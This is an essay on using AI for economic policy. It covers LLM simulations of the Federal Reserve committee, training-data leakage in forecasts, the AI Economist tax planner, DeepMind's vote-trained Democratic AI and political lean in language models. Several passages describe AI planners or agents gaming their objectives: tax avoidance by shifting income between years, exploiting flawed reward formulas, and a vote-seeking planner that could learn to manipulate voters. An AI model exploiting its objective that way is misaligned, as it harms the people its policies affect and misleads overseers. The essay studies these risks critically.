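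The researchers also reset the simulation before every meeting by giving it the rate the Fed had chosen last time, so its errors never carry over from one meeting to the next. This matters most in 2022, when the Fed raised rates by 75 basis points at four meetings in a row. The paper describes the simulated committee as raising them by 50 basis points each time, but its table of errors implies increases of only about 23 to 38. The four shortfalls add up to almost 1.8 percentage points. Without the resets, the simulated committee might have caught up later, but Holm-Hadulla notes that accuracy was "much lower" in a test without them.

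### When a president wants a lower rate

The more novel use of the simulation is to test situations that have rarely occurred. In one experiment, a president demands an interest rate cut of one percentage point at the July 2026 meeting. In the first version, only the chair knows about the demand. The researchers varied how far the chair's proposal moved towards the president's rate, from not at all to the whole way, and ran each case five times.

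Pressure on the chair alone had essentially no effect. Even when the chair proposed exactly what the president wanted, the committee set a rate of 3.80%, compared with 3.81% without pressure. Most of the other members voted against the proposal, and the committee defaulted to the median view. Proposals were more likely to pass when the president asked for an increase, which was closer to what members already favoured, and between 20% and 25% of those proposals passed.

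In the second version, the president campaigned for a lower rate in public, where every member heard it. The message contained no new information about the economy, yet the final rate fell by about 10 basis points. When the president demanded an increase instead, the rate rose by about 11. Voting rules can't block this kind of influence because it changes what the members want before they vote.

Kazinnik and Sinclair interpret the public demand as a focal point, a number that helps people coordinate, and compare it with Richard Nixon's pressure on the Fed before the 1972 election. But the same result could come from a weakness of language models, which may drift towards a number just because it is in their instructions. The similar response to demands in both directions also fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, the experiment is better evidence of the risk of replacing central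 bankers with language models than of how central bankers behave.

The first draft of *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025) shows how much simulated Federal Reserve decisions can depend on the researchers' assumptions. The researchers penalized simulated committee members for voting for high rates, on the theory that some hoped for promotion under a president who wanted low rates. They gave Christopher Waller a 90% chance of becoming the next chair, and the simulated Waller then dissented in 88% of meetings, though the rate barely changed. In January 2026, the president nominated Kevin Warsh as chair, who was not on the committee.

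Holm-Hadulla raises two further objections. In the simulation, all the members read the same material, while real ones get their news from different places and may form different beliefs as a result. Real committees also decide several things at once, including what to say about future rates. This can remove the stable middle position on which the voting formula relies. Suppose three members must choose between cutting now, holding while promising a later cut, and holding without a promise:

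| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Cut now | Hold and promise | Hold, no promise |
| Member B | Hold and promise | Hold, no promise | Cut now |
| Member C | Hold, no promise | Cut now | Hold and promise |

Two of the three members prefer cutting now to holding with a promise, two prefer holding with a promise to holding without one, and two prefer holding without a promise to cutting now. Every option loses to another, so the outcome depends on the order of the votes, and whoever sets the agenda has more power than in a simple vote on the rate.

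### Why a good prediction is not a good decision

A system that predicted the Fed perfectly would repeat all of the Fed's mistakes. In January 2022, the simulated committee raised interest rates by about 30 basis points, while the Fed left them near zero. This counts as one of the simulation's twelve largest errors in the test. But consumer prices had risen by 7% over the previous year, and many economists now think the Fed should have acted sooner, so the simulated committee's decision may have been better.

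Evaluating an AI's policy advice requires estimating what would have happened to inflation and employment if the Fed had followed it. Nobody observed that, so the estimate has to come from a model of the economy. People may also change their behaviour once an AI sets policy, a problem economists call the Lucas critique.

People would also need to agree on what counts as a good result. In another of Kazinnik and Sinclair's experiments, unemployment rises from 4.3% to 5.4% while core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, stays above 3%. The simulated committee of mid-2026 responds by cutting rates to 2.96% by the end of the year. Given the same data, a committee with four of its twelve members replaced by people known for worrying more about inflation raises rates to 4.06%, and one with four who worry more about jobs cuts them to 2.38%. Better forecasts would narrow the members' disagreement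 about what is likely to happen, but much of the gap of almost 1.7 points could remain, because they would still disagree about how much unemployment is worth accepting to reduce inflation.

### Late and revised data

AI forecasts depend on figures that statisticians later correct. On 1 August 2025, two days after the Fed met, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of the jobs created in May and June by 258,000. Even a model with unlimited capacity would have had the same wrong numbers as the committee. When Kazinnik and Sinclair's first draft added a similar revision to its scenario of political pressure, the average interest rate fell from about 4.38% to 4.30%.

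Revisions to the data can also make a test misleading. If researchers give a model today's figures for 2008, it has information that nobody had at the time. Kazinnik and Sinclair avoid this by using an archive that stores the data as they stood on each date, and the Czech bank does so by testing live. A model can learn that early figures tend to be too high or too low and adjust for that, but only if there are enough past revisions to learn from. Countries that publish late or irregularly have the fewest.

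### Outcomes in the training data

Another problem with testing language models on past events is that their training data includes accounts of what happened. A model trained in 2023 and asked to forecast inflation for 2021 may appear to forecast while drawing on articles that report the answer. Researchers call this leakage, and it affects any historical test of a language model, even when the prompt contains only data available at the time.

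In *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB*, the Czech National Bank tested how well OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 2 could forecast Czech inflation. Central Banking's *CNB study highlights AI’s limits as inflation forecasting tool* reports that the test asked for forecasts one year ahead between 2019 and 2024, and that the bank did not think AI could yet replace its traditional models. Most of those years were over before the developers finished training the two models. The training data could therefore have included some of the inflation figures the models were asked to forecast, which makes the disappointing result more convincing. But both models are now well out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

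To test for leakage, Kazinnik and Sinclair asked GPT-4o what the Fed had decided at each meeting, without giving it any data, and it correctly stated the rate change for 97% of them. They still argue that the simulation doesn't use this memory. Its average error was 8.2 basis points for the 196 meetings before GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and 9.1 for the 22 meetings after. Nine of its ten largest errors were also at meetings whose outcomes GPT-4o had recalled correctly.

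This is good evidence that the simulation isn't simply recalling past decisions. It doesn't rule out subtler leakage, because a model that can't recall the exact decision may still benefit from training on accounts of how a crisis developed. The share of decisions classified correctly is also less reassuring than the average error. The simulation got 78% right over the 23 meetings from 2023 to 2026, a period that nearly matches the post-cutoff group, compared with 92% across all earlier years. It did about as badly in 2015–2019, which GPT-4o's training data covered, so both periods may just have been harder to predict. In September 2024, when the Fed cut its rate by half a percentage point, the simulated committee left the rate almost unchanged.

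The only fully reliable way to test an AI's forecasts is to record them before the outcome is known. Kazinnik and Sinclair cite work by Alam and colleagues in which ChatGPT seemed competitive when tested on past inflation but did badly when forecasting future inflation.

### Breaks with the past

A learned system depends on the relationships in its training data still holding. Each tree in a random forest forecasts growth by averaging past growth rates, so the forest can't predict a fall deeper than the worst quarter in its data. A random forest trained on Czech data up to 2019 could not have predicted the collapse of spring 2020, however sharply electricity use and truck traffic fell. Linear models can forecast values outside the range of past data, but in them a shock ten times as large always has ten times the effect.

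The simulated Fed had similar trouble with extremes. In March 2020 the real committee cut the rate by a full percentage point at an emergency meeting, and the simulated one cut it by about a third of a point. It usually moved in the right direction when the Fed took unusual steps, but not far enough.

Economists also forecast badly at such moments, but unlike numerical models, they can use information outside the usual data series. An economist who hears that the government will close factories on Monday can lower the forecast immediately, before electricity use changes. Language models can read the announcement too, so combining them with numerical models might reduce the forecast errors that breaks cause. The combined system would still have few comparable events for estimating the size of the effect.

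### Hayek, Lange and unrecorded knowledge

All of these methods rely on recorded information. Twentieth-century economists disputed whether such information could ever be enough to run an economy. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that socialist planners could not calculate sensibly, because without markets for machines and raw materials there would be no prices to show what those things were worth. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the prices by trial and error, announcing a price for each good, then raising it if there was a shortage and lowering it if there was a surplus.

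Friedrich Hayek answered in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that this misunderstood the problem. Much of the knowledge that matters concerns "particular circumstances of time and place", such as a ship about to sail half empty. It is scattered among millions of people, changes constantly and is lost when statisticians add it up. Prices let people act on it without collecting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, though few of them need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

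Lange returned to the subject in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). He now thought the task was easy because a computer could solve the equations for supply and demand in less than a second. He called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". He accepted that computers had limits, but thought they were better than markets for planning long-term investment, because market prices mostly reflect present conditions.

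This reply doesn't explain how a computer would get the information it needs. Suppose that at a price of p, factories want 100 − p tonnes of tin and mines supply p tonnes, so demand equals supply at a price of 50. An engineer then finds a way to use less tin, and demand falls to 80 − p. The right price is now 40. A computer can solve either equation instantly, but it will keep giving 50 until someone enters the new demand.

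The engineer's employer may prefer not to tell a planner that the factory needs less tin. In a market, using less tin saves the firm money at once, but under a planner, reporting the saving might only mean a smaller allocation next year. More computing power doesn't remove the incentive to hide it, though a system that compares many factories could catch some of the false reports.

AI gives Lange's side a better argument than it had in 1967, because much more local activity now leaves a record. The Czech bank's truck data are one example, and the position of a ship like Hayek's half-empty one is probably available online. Language models can also use reports and messages that don't fit into a statistical table. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI can turn local knowledge into a form that others can use, and that this may favour more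 centralised control. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela reject the idea of a planned economy run by computers in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023). They argue that market prices come from people trading what they own, so without that trade the computer would have no market prices to collect.

The dispute is less stark for most economic policy, because a government that uses AI can leave markets in place and learn from their prices. A central bank, for example, sets one short-term interest rate and lets borrowers and lenders agree on the terms of their loans. Hayek's objection is stronger when officials make detailed choices, such as which firms to subsidize, because these depend on the kind of knowledge he described.

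The Fed doesn't rely on statistics alone. Before each meeting, its regional banks ask local businesses how they are doing and publish the answers in a report called the Beige Book. Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation generates its own version by combining the latest official one with web searches for each district. Its report on the Dallas district in July 2025 opened with Texas sales tax figures from March and a planned steel plant in Ascension Parish, which is in southern Louisiana and belongs to the Atlanta district. A Dallas business owner probably wouldn't have made that mistake, and might have mentioned something that wasn't online, such as a cancelled order.

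## Can an AI system work out the best tax policy?

Someone has to give an AI planner a goal before it can look for the best tax policy. Economists faced the same problem before anyone used AI. Emmanuel Saez's formula for the top rate of income tax, which later became the benchmark for AI planners, shows how much the best rate depends on the goal.

### Saez's formula for the top rate

The formula gives the best rate to charge on each extra dollar earned above the top tax threshold:

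top rate = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

- g is the value that society places on an extra dollar for a top earner, relative to an extra dollar of government revenue. If g is 0.5, the top earner's dollar counts as fifty cents.
- a describes how top incomes are spread out. It is the average income of people above the threshold, divided by the amount by which that average exceeds the threshold. A lower a means that more of the income lies far above the threshold, where a higher rate raises more money.
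- e is the elasticity of income, or how strongly people respond to tax. It is the percentage by which top earners' reported income rises when the share they keep of each extra dollar rises by 1%.

In the United States, a is about 1.5, and 0.25 is a middling estimate of e. If g is 0, the best top rate is 1/1.375, or 73%. If g is 0.5, it is 0.5/0.875, or 57%. Both calculations use the same data and differ only in g, the value placed on the rich person's extra dollar.

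To see where these numbers come from, suppose the threshold is $400,000 and people above it earn $1.2 million on average. The government raises the top rate from 57% to 58%. If nobody reacted, it would collect another 1% of the $800,000 above the threshold, or $8,000 per person. But top earners keep about 2.3% less of each extra dollar, so their reported income falls by around 0.6%, or $7,000, and the government loses about $4,000 in tax on that income. Overall, the government gains about $4,000 per person, while each top earner is about $8,000 worse off. If g is 0.5, that loss counts as $4,000 and cancels the gain, so 57% was already the best rate. If g is 0, the government should keep raising the rate to 73%, beyond which increases bring in no more money.

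The data still matter a great deal. Published estimates of e for high-earning Americans include 0.17 and 0.57, and the best rate changes with them:

| | g = 0 | g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.17 | 80% | 66% |
| e = 0.25 | 73% | 57% |
| e = 0.57 | 54% | 37% |

*Deep mechanism design*, a review of AI research on economic rules by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), puts the range of optimal rates at roughly 20% to 80%, depending on the assumed elasticity. Better evidence could narrow the differences between the rows of the table, but not between the columns. Even the elasticity, e, is partly a political choice, because a government that closes loopholes makes tax harder to avoid, which lowers e and raises the optimal rate.

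Anyone who sees only the recommended rate also can't tell the two kinds of assumption apart. A top rate of 57% follows from g = 0.5 and e = 0.25, but also from g = 0 and e = 0.5. An adviser who wanted lower taxes on the rich could therefore justify them either by valuing rich people's money more highly or by assuming that rich people respond more strongly to tax.

### The AI Economist

Saez's formula treats each person's response to tax as independent of everyone else's. In a real economy, a tax on builders can reduce the incomes of the people who sell them bricks. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) tried to capture such effects by simulating a small economy in which a planner finds tax rates by reinforcement learning. Most of the team worked at the software company Salesforce.

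Four simulated workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house earns its builder 11 to 22 coins, depending on skill. Each worker learns by trial and error to maximise its own well-being, which rises with coins and falls with effort. Nobody programmed the workers to specialise, but the less skilled ones came to focus on gathering materials and selling them to the most skilled, who built the houses.

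Each game has ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year the simulation divides the revenue equally. Like a tax authority, the planner can see what people earn and trade, but not how skilled they are or how hard they work.

Training is unstable because the workers and the planner learn at the same time. When the planner changes the tax, it changes which work is worth doing, and the best tax changes again as the workers adapt. If the planner tries high rates at random early on, the workers can also learn that no work is worth doing. The researchers therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced taxes under a cap that rose gradually from 10% to 100%.

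The planner's main objective was:

score = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − G × N/(N − 1), where N is the number of workers and G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything.

Multiplying the two may look like a neutral compromise, but it contains a definite view of who counts. For four workers, the score is exactly equal to:

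2 × (poorest worker's coins) + 4/3 × (second poorest's) + 2/3 × (second richest's) + 0 × (richest's)

If the workers have 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, for example, both formulas give 66.7. An extra coin for the richest worker raises productivity but lowers equality by just enough to cancel the gain, so the objective in effect sets g to 0 for that worker. It also leaves out effort, so giving people more free time doesn't in itself raise the planner's score.

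On this objective, the planner scored 16% higher than Saez's formula, which was the best of the alternatives. Compared with an economy without taxes, equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower. However, the researchers had set up Saez's formula to pursue a somewhat different objective, so the comparison favoured the planner. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a revised version of *The AI Economist*, gave the formula whichever elasticity worked best for each objective, and the planner's lead was smaller:

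| Objective | Planner's lead over Saez, 4 workers | Planner's lead over Saez, 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |
| Total well-being, with more weight on low earners | 8% | 2% |

The revised version also tested the planner in a simpler economy, where 100 workers each made a single decision and didn't trade. The planner set almost the same rates as Saez's formula, so the method seems to work where economists already know the answer. In the economy with trade, the formula did worse mainly because it ignores workers' effects on one another. When the planner raised the tax on the most skilled builder's income, the builder bought less wood and stone, the prices of both fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, even though their incomes were far too low for the higher rate to apply.

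The workers also learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. This worked because the planner often charged lower rates on some high incomes than on middle ones. If the rate is 30% on the first 100 coins a year and 10% on anything above that, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 60 in total, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 40. Even so, the planner still beat Saez's formula. The workers did not shift their income this way under a version of the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income.

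The 2020 study included a trial in which people recruited online in the United States played five-minute games in groups of four for real money. The researchers removed trading because they couldn't build a usable interface for it, cut the income brackets to a third of their size because people earned less than the simulated workers, and used one fixed schedule that had done well in simulation. In 51 games, the AI's schedule no longer had a 16% lead over Saez's on equality times productivity, and the two scored about the same. In another 60 games, it beat every alternative on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players' well-being. This result is encouraging but a little odd, because that measure is closer to the goal the researchers had given Saez's formula than to the planner's training goal.

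Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their results were "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". Tacchetti and colleagues point out that the original planner charged more than 50% at every level of income and up to 80% on lower incomes. Few governments would propose such rates, even though the equal payments left low earners better off overall. Zheng and colleagues also warned that someone could manipulate a larger version to increase inequality and "hide this action behind the results of an AI system". Such a person could do this easily by changing the objective. Replacing the weights 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0 with four equal ones would make total income the planner's goal, and the resulting schedule would still be optimal in the sense that no other schedule scored higher.

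### What followed

Researchers soon applied the method to other problems. In one study that Tacchetti and colleagues describe, a planner searched for a response to Covid-19 that would minimise deaths without reducing employment too much, and someone again had to decide how large a reduction was acceptable.

Gasztowtt and colleagues tested how much the AI Economist's planner depended on its data by replacing everything it observed about the workers with a fixed row of ones. Its performance didn't change. Apparently, a single set of tax rates was good enough for that simulated world, so the planner gained nothing from reacting to events. This weakens the claim that AI will make better policy because it can absorb more data, although a real economy changes in many more ways, and reacting might help there.

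The researchers then replaced the planner with a language model. They described the problem in words, asked the model for a set of tax rates, reported the result and asked again. In a game about sharing apple trees, GPT-4o mini settled on a good tax after about 36,000 steps of simulation, while the AI Economist's method took 984,000 steps and did slightly worse. The language models did much worse when the researchers left out the description and asked them only to maximise an unnamed quantity. They were also too cautious. In a game where players had to leave the apples to clean a river, the models tended not to raise the reward for cleaning high enough, and ended with lower scores than the AI Economist's method. A language model might similarly fail to recommend an unusual tax schedule even if it were the best one.

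In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models for the taxpayers as well. Their simulation has 100 workers whose skills follow American census data. Each worker has a short biography and chooses how many hours to work, and the planner adjusts the seven federal tax brackets. With long enough tax years, the planner reached 90% of the best possible score. The paper describes the outcome as better than Saez's formula in one place and similar to it in another. *TaxAgent* (2025), another planner built on a language model, produced the "most favorable social outcome" of four tax systems in its developers' own simulation, ahead of Saez's formula.

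The biographies in *LLM Economist* give interests a new way to influence tax recommendations. One describes an entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as "a punishment for success". In one version of the simulation, the model playing this worker decides whether the entrepreneur is satisfied, for example by checking that the tax leaves at least 65% of the next dollar earned. Dissatisfaction brings a penalty that can halve the worker's well-being, and the planner tries to avoid such penalties. If the biography had described someone content to keep 50%, the best tax schedule might well have been different. Whoever writes the biographies therefore influences the recommended taxes, and readers of the final recommendation probably won't notice.

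These experiments used small models from 2024, and a current model would probably find good rates faster. The rates it found would still depend on the objective and the simulated population that people gave it.

### The Lucas critique

The American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people will change their behaviour in response to it. Suppose a government estimates e from thirty years of data in which the top rate rarely changed, then lets an AI planner revise the rate every year. High earners now have a reason to move income from high-rate years to low-rate years. The old data contain little of this behaviour, so the estimate of e will be too low and the planner will set the rate too high.

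Zheng and colleagues state that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique". This is largely true inside the simulation, because the workers train under a wide range of random taxes and learn a response to each. The planner therefore doesn't have to assume that they will behave as they did under the old rates. Their tax avoidance is good evidence that they adapt.

A government that wanted to use the results would face the same problem again. The researchers chose how much the simulated workers dislike effort and how quickly extra money loses its value to them. To make those numbers realistic, someone would have to estimate them from how real people behaved under past policies. The simulated workers can also adapt only in ways the programmers allowed, so they can't emigrate, set up a company, hide income or lobby for an exemption. In the trial with people, players blocked one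 another's access to wood and stone and trapped rivals in corners, which the simulated workers hadn't learned to do.

This limit also applies to *LLM Economist*, which uses language models to simulate workers. The models' training text covers emigration and tax havens, but a simulated worker can respond to tax only by choosing how many hours to work, from 0 to 100 a week. That text was also written under existing tax systems, and people's complaints about a tax may be a poor guide to what they will do about it.

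A planner also needs to give people time to adjust to a tax before measuring its effects. When Karten and colleagues let the planner change taxes every 8 steps, before the simulated workers had adjusted, it reached only 62% of the best score, compared with 90% when it waited 128 steps. Real people may take decades to adjust fully, since tax can affect which career a teenager chooses. Governments are unlikely to wait that long, but a planner that evaluated a tax on its first few years would have the same problem as the one that changed taxes every 8 steps.

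### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. He was writing about central banks, which had begun to target measures of the money supply. People now use Goodhart's law more broadly to mean that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target.

For a tax planner, this can happen because taxpayers change what it measures. The workers who alternated good and bad years were not meaningfully poorer in their bad years, but the tax system treated them as if they were. Real taxpayers could go further and influence the planner's training. Tacchetti and colleagues note that people who know a system is learning from their behaviour may try to sway it. If high earners reported less income during a trial, so that e appeared to be 0.5 instead of 0.25, Saez's formula with g = 0 would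 recommend a top rate of 57% instead of 73%. They would then get a permanent tax cut by reporting less income temporarily, without having to persuade or bribe anyone.

The planner can also exploit flaws in its objective. Suppose that under one tax schedule four workers each earn 100 coins in a 40-hour week, and under another they each earn 105 in a 60-hour week. Equality times productivity is 400 in the first case and 420 in the second, so the planner would choose the second, though most people would probably prefer the first.

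An objective based on well-being avoids that flaw but can have others. Karten and colleagues divide each worker's well-being by the worker's income before tax and add up the results, so that poorer people count for more. A worker with an income of 100 and a well-being of 10 contributes 0.10 to the score. If a new tax discourages the worker so much that income falls to 50 and well-being to 8, the contribution rises to 0.16, even though the worker is worse off. The total amount of work held up in the published runs, so the planner doesn't seem to have found this loophole, but a more capable one might.

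Simulation can expose tax avoidance before a law takes effect, if the simulated workers are able to avoid the tax. Researchers can also train a planner on one objective and judge it by several others, which would reveal the 60-hour week if one of the others counted free time. But a simulation contains only what someone thought to include. If well-being in the simulation depends only on money and effort, no test within it will show that a tax has closed village shops or made people feel cheated.

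### Training an AI to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried to avoid writing an objective at all. The team, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, trained a system to design the rule for sharing money that would win the most votes from the people living under it.

The study used a game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, every player receives some coins and chooses how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. In most games, one player receives 10 coins a round and the other three receive between 2 and 8.

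If the rule divides the fund equally, a player who contributes one coin gets back only 0.4, because the coin grows to 1.6 and four people share it. Everyone would gain if everyone contributed, but each player does better by holding back, and contributions decline over time. The researchers compared the AI's rule with equal division and two other rules. A libertarian rule returns each player's contribution plus 60%. A liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the share of their coins they contributed, so giving 2 coins out of 2 earns more than giving 5 out of 10.

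The table shows what each rule would pay if the richer player gave 5 of 10 coins and the others each gave both of their coins. The last column gives the share of real players who preferred the AI's rule in the experiments, across all starting conditions.

| Rule | Payment to the richer player | Payment to each poorer player | Votes for the AI's rule over this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
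| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule in this example, the richer player puts in 5 coins and gets back 2.5. Real players in that position tended not to increase their contributions as the game went on, which left less for everyone to share.

Training the AI on live players would have been too slow, so the researchers built simulated players that imitated the choices of about 4,000 earlier participants. The AI tried rules on the simulated players and learned which rules won their votes. New people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to play again for more money. About 2,500 people took part in the three comparisons in the table.

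The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but was harsher on players who contributed little. Those who put in less than about half their coins got almost nothing. The AI's rule beat the liberal egalitarian rule most clearly when everyone started with the same amount, winning 64.5% of the vote. Under the most unequal starting conditions it got 47.4%, which was not reliably different from half.

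The AI also did better than people at the same task. The researchers trained 61 former players as referees to divide the fund and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In games with 244 new players, 62.4% preferred the AI's rule. The human referees gave too little to poorer players who had contributed generously. Players didn't know which referee was the AI, and Koster and colleagues accept that some might have voted differently if they had known.

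Another experiment bears directly on the Lucas critique. The researchers trained a second AI on simulated players that were perfectly selfish and rational, instead of ones that imitated people. Its rule gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. In practice the richer player soon stopped contributing, everyone ended up with less, and 57.2% of people preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. But the players that imitated people had learned from people living under other rules, so they might not respond to a new one as real people would. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox, because designing a good rule requires a good model of people, which requires data from people living under that rule.

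Koster's team dealt with this by collecting fresh data and training again. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later project that started with a random rule and, after about seven rounds of voting and retraining, had one that beat strong alternatives designed by people. Repeated retraining is probably the best answer to the Lucas critique so far, but it works because a game takes half an hour. A government can test a benefit in a few towns, but it can't try seven versions of the income tax on successive populations.

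### Does voting settle the objective?

Koster and colleagues argue that their method spares AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, from having to choose an objective. Nobody had to decide in advance how much equality was worth, but the method still involved other choices. The simulated players voted according to how much they received relative to the coins they started with, so an extra coin did five times as much to win over a player who started with 2 coins as one who started with 10. The researchers had good reason to use this rule, since it best predicted how real players voted. But it works much like the weights in a social welfare function, and it was based on the votes of a particular group of people, recruited online in Britain and the United States.

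Someone must also decide how to combine the votes. Koster's team used a simple majority. As with the three central bankers, majority votes can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), reports no such cycles in a tournament among simulated versions of the rival rules. Cycles are more likely in a real tax system, which has many more dimensions than a rule for sharing one fund.

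Majority voting can also harm minorities, as it harmed 49 of Tullock's farmers. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest adding minority protections to the objective, as constitutions do, but people would then be choosing part of the objective by hand again. In their game, the minority was the rich player, who was safe from the other three mainly because everyone depended on that player's contributions. A minority with little to contribute would not have this protection. The winning rule paid almost nothing to players who gave less than half their coins, which may be fair in a game where anyone can give. In a real economy, some people contribute little because they are ill or caring for a relative, and a planner trained only to win votes would support them only if enough other voters cared.

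Training an AI to win votes restores a motive that supporters of AI hoped to remove, the need to please voters. If voters mostly remember the last few months, the planner could learn to create its own political budget cycle. Koster's system had little opportunity to do this because it had no memory and wasn't told which round it was in. In a variant of *LLM Economist*, workers vote each year on whether to keep the planner, and candidates write platforms to persuade them. Karten and colleagues report that this improved the results. But real candidates can win votes with an appealing platform as well as with a good tax schedule.

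Tacchetti and colleagues call training on votes "only a limited version of democracy", because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and leadership. Voters in a real debate can change their minds about what a tax is for, while the players in the game could only choose between two rules. Koster and colleagues say their results don't support "AI government", and that elected representatives should decide whether to adopt a policy designed by an AI.

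Elected representatives could make the value judgement and leave the search to the planner, much as legislatures set goals for central banks. A Treasury could ask the planner for the best top rate under several values of g. With a = 1.5 and e = 0.25, the best rate is 73% when g is 0, 67% at 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.75. Ministers would then have to say which they preferred, and voters could disagree. If a minister asks a language model for the best top rate without specifying g, the answer will still imply a value of g, which may reflect political leanings the model acquired in training.

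## Do language models lean to one side on economic questions?

Training can give a language model political leanings that nobody chose. If those leanings consistently favour the same people, they have the same effect as a hidden interest.

Most models that researchers have tested lean somewhat left on economic questions. They give a lot of weight to jobs and equality, and they are right about the effects of government intervention more often when it works than when it doesn't. But the lean varies a lot between models, and its size depends on how researchers ask the questions. A few recent models show no lean on questions of economic fact.

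### How much weight models give to jobs, prices and debt

Asking a model whether it cares more about jobs or inflation would reveal little, because it can answer that both matter. A conjoint experiment forces a choice. The researcher describes policy packages whose features vary independently, asks for a score for each package, and works out how much each feature moves the score. Suppose a model gives these scores out of 100:

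| | Inflation of 2% | Inflation of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Low unemployment | 80 | 70 |
| High unemployment | 60 | 50 |

Packages with low unemployment average 75 and those with high unemployment average 55, so unemployment has a weight of 20. The same calculation gives inflation a weight of 10. This model would therefore rate low unemployment with 5% inflation above high unemployment with lower inflation, although nobody asked it to compare the two directly.

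Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, ran a larger version with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model played a minister or central bank governor and scored five kinds of policy: fiscal stimulus, an interest rate decision, freer trade, tax reform and new regulation. Each policy description included forecasts for seven outcomes, each set at one of two levels. Chupilkin asked about all 128 combinations for each policy 100 times, for 64,000 answers in all. Four other models then scored the fiscal stimulus.

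| Outcome | Levels compared | Effect on score, GPT-4o-mini, all policies | Range across five models, fiscal stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Lower or higher | −15.9 | −12.1 to −41.7 |
| Environmental harm | Falls or rises | −14.5 | −6.8 to −22.6 |
| Inequality (Gini index, 0 to 100) | Falls or rises by 2 points | −14.3 | −9.2 to −17.4 |
| Risk of bank stress | Stable or higher | −12.7 | −6.7 to −15.0 |
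| Public debt | Below 60% or at 90% of GDP | −9.0 | −5.8 to −17.7 |
| Inflation | Near 2% or at 5% | −7.1 | −1.7 to −11.9 |
| Growth | Raised by 0.5 or 2 points | +2.9 | −0.9 to +6.3 |

Chupilkin concludes that the models are left of centre. Unemployment had the largest effect in all five models, but the rest of the ranking is less secure because each weight depends on the gap between the two levels compared. Both growth forecasts were good news and differed by only 1.5 points, so comparing a boom with a recession would probably have given growth a larger weight. A four-point difference in the Gini index, however, is a big change for two years. No economists or voters scored the same packages, so the experiment can't show that the models give unemployment more weight than people do.

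The weights also changed with the role GPT-4o-mini played, roughly as priorities differ between the real jobs. High inflation counted 12.9 points against a package when the model played a central bank governor, compared with 5 to 6 points when it played a minister.

### Mistakes about cause and effect

Researchers can compare a model's claims about a policy's effects with evidence, but they can't mark the weight it gives to a goal right or wrong, since that weight expresses a value. A lean in the claims about effects is also harder for users to notice. A user who reads in a model's answer that a higher minimum wage doesn't reduce employment will probably take it as a summary of research.

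*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models for this kind of lean. The researchers began with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each about whether one thing raised or lowered another. Without seeing the results, four language models judged what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. Two economics professors checked a sample of the labels and accepted 94% and 98% of them.

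The published result matched the intervention side's expectation in 507 of the disputed findings and the market side's in 371, for a total of 878. The models read a description of the setting and had to predict whether the effect was positive, negative, absent or mixed.

| Model | Wrong when evidence favours intervention | Wrong when evidence favours markets |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 closed models | 27.5% | 35.9% |
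| Average of 7 open models | 33.9% | 48.1% |
| Qwen 3-8B (Alibaba, open) | 24.5% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 25.6% | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 17.4% | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 31.6% | 28.3% |

Seventeen of the 20 models made more mistakes when the evidence favoured markets. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned slightly the other way, and the newest models in the test generally had smaller gaps. The average gap was about 20 points in healthcare and 15 in welfare, but only 1 in trade. The overall gap remained across five rewordings of the prompt and shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points when Lee and colleagues compared findings of similar difficulty.

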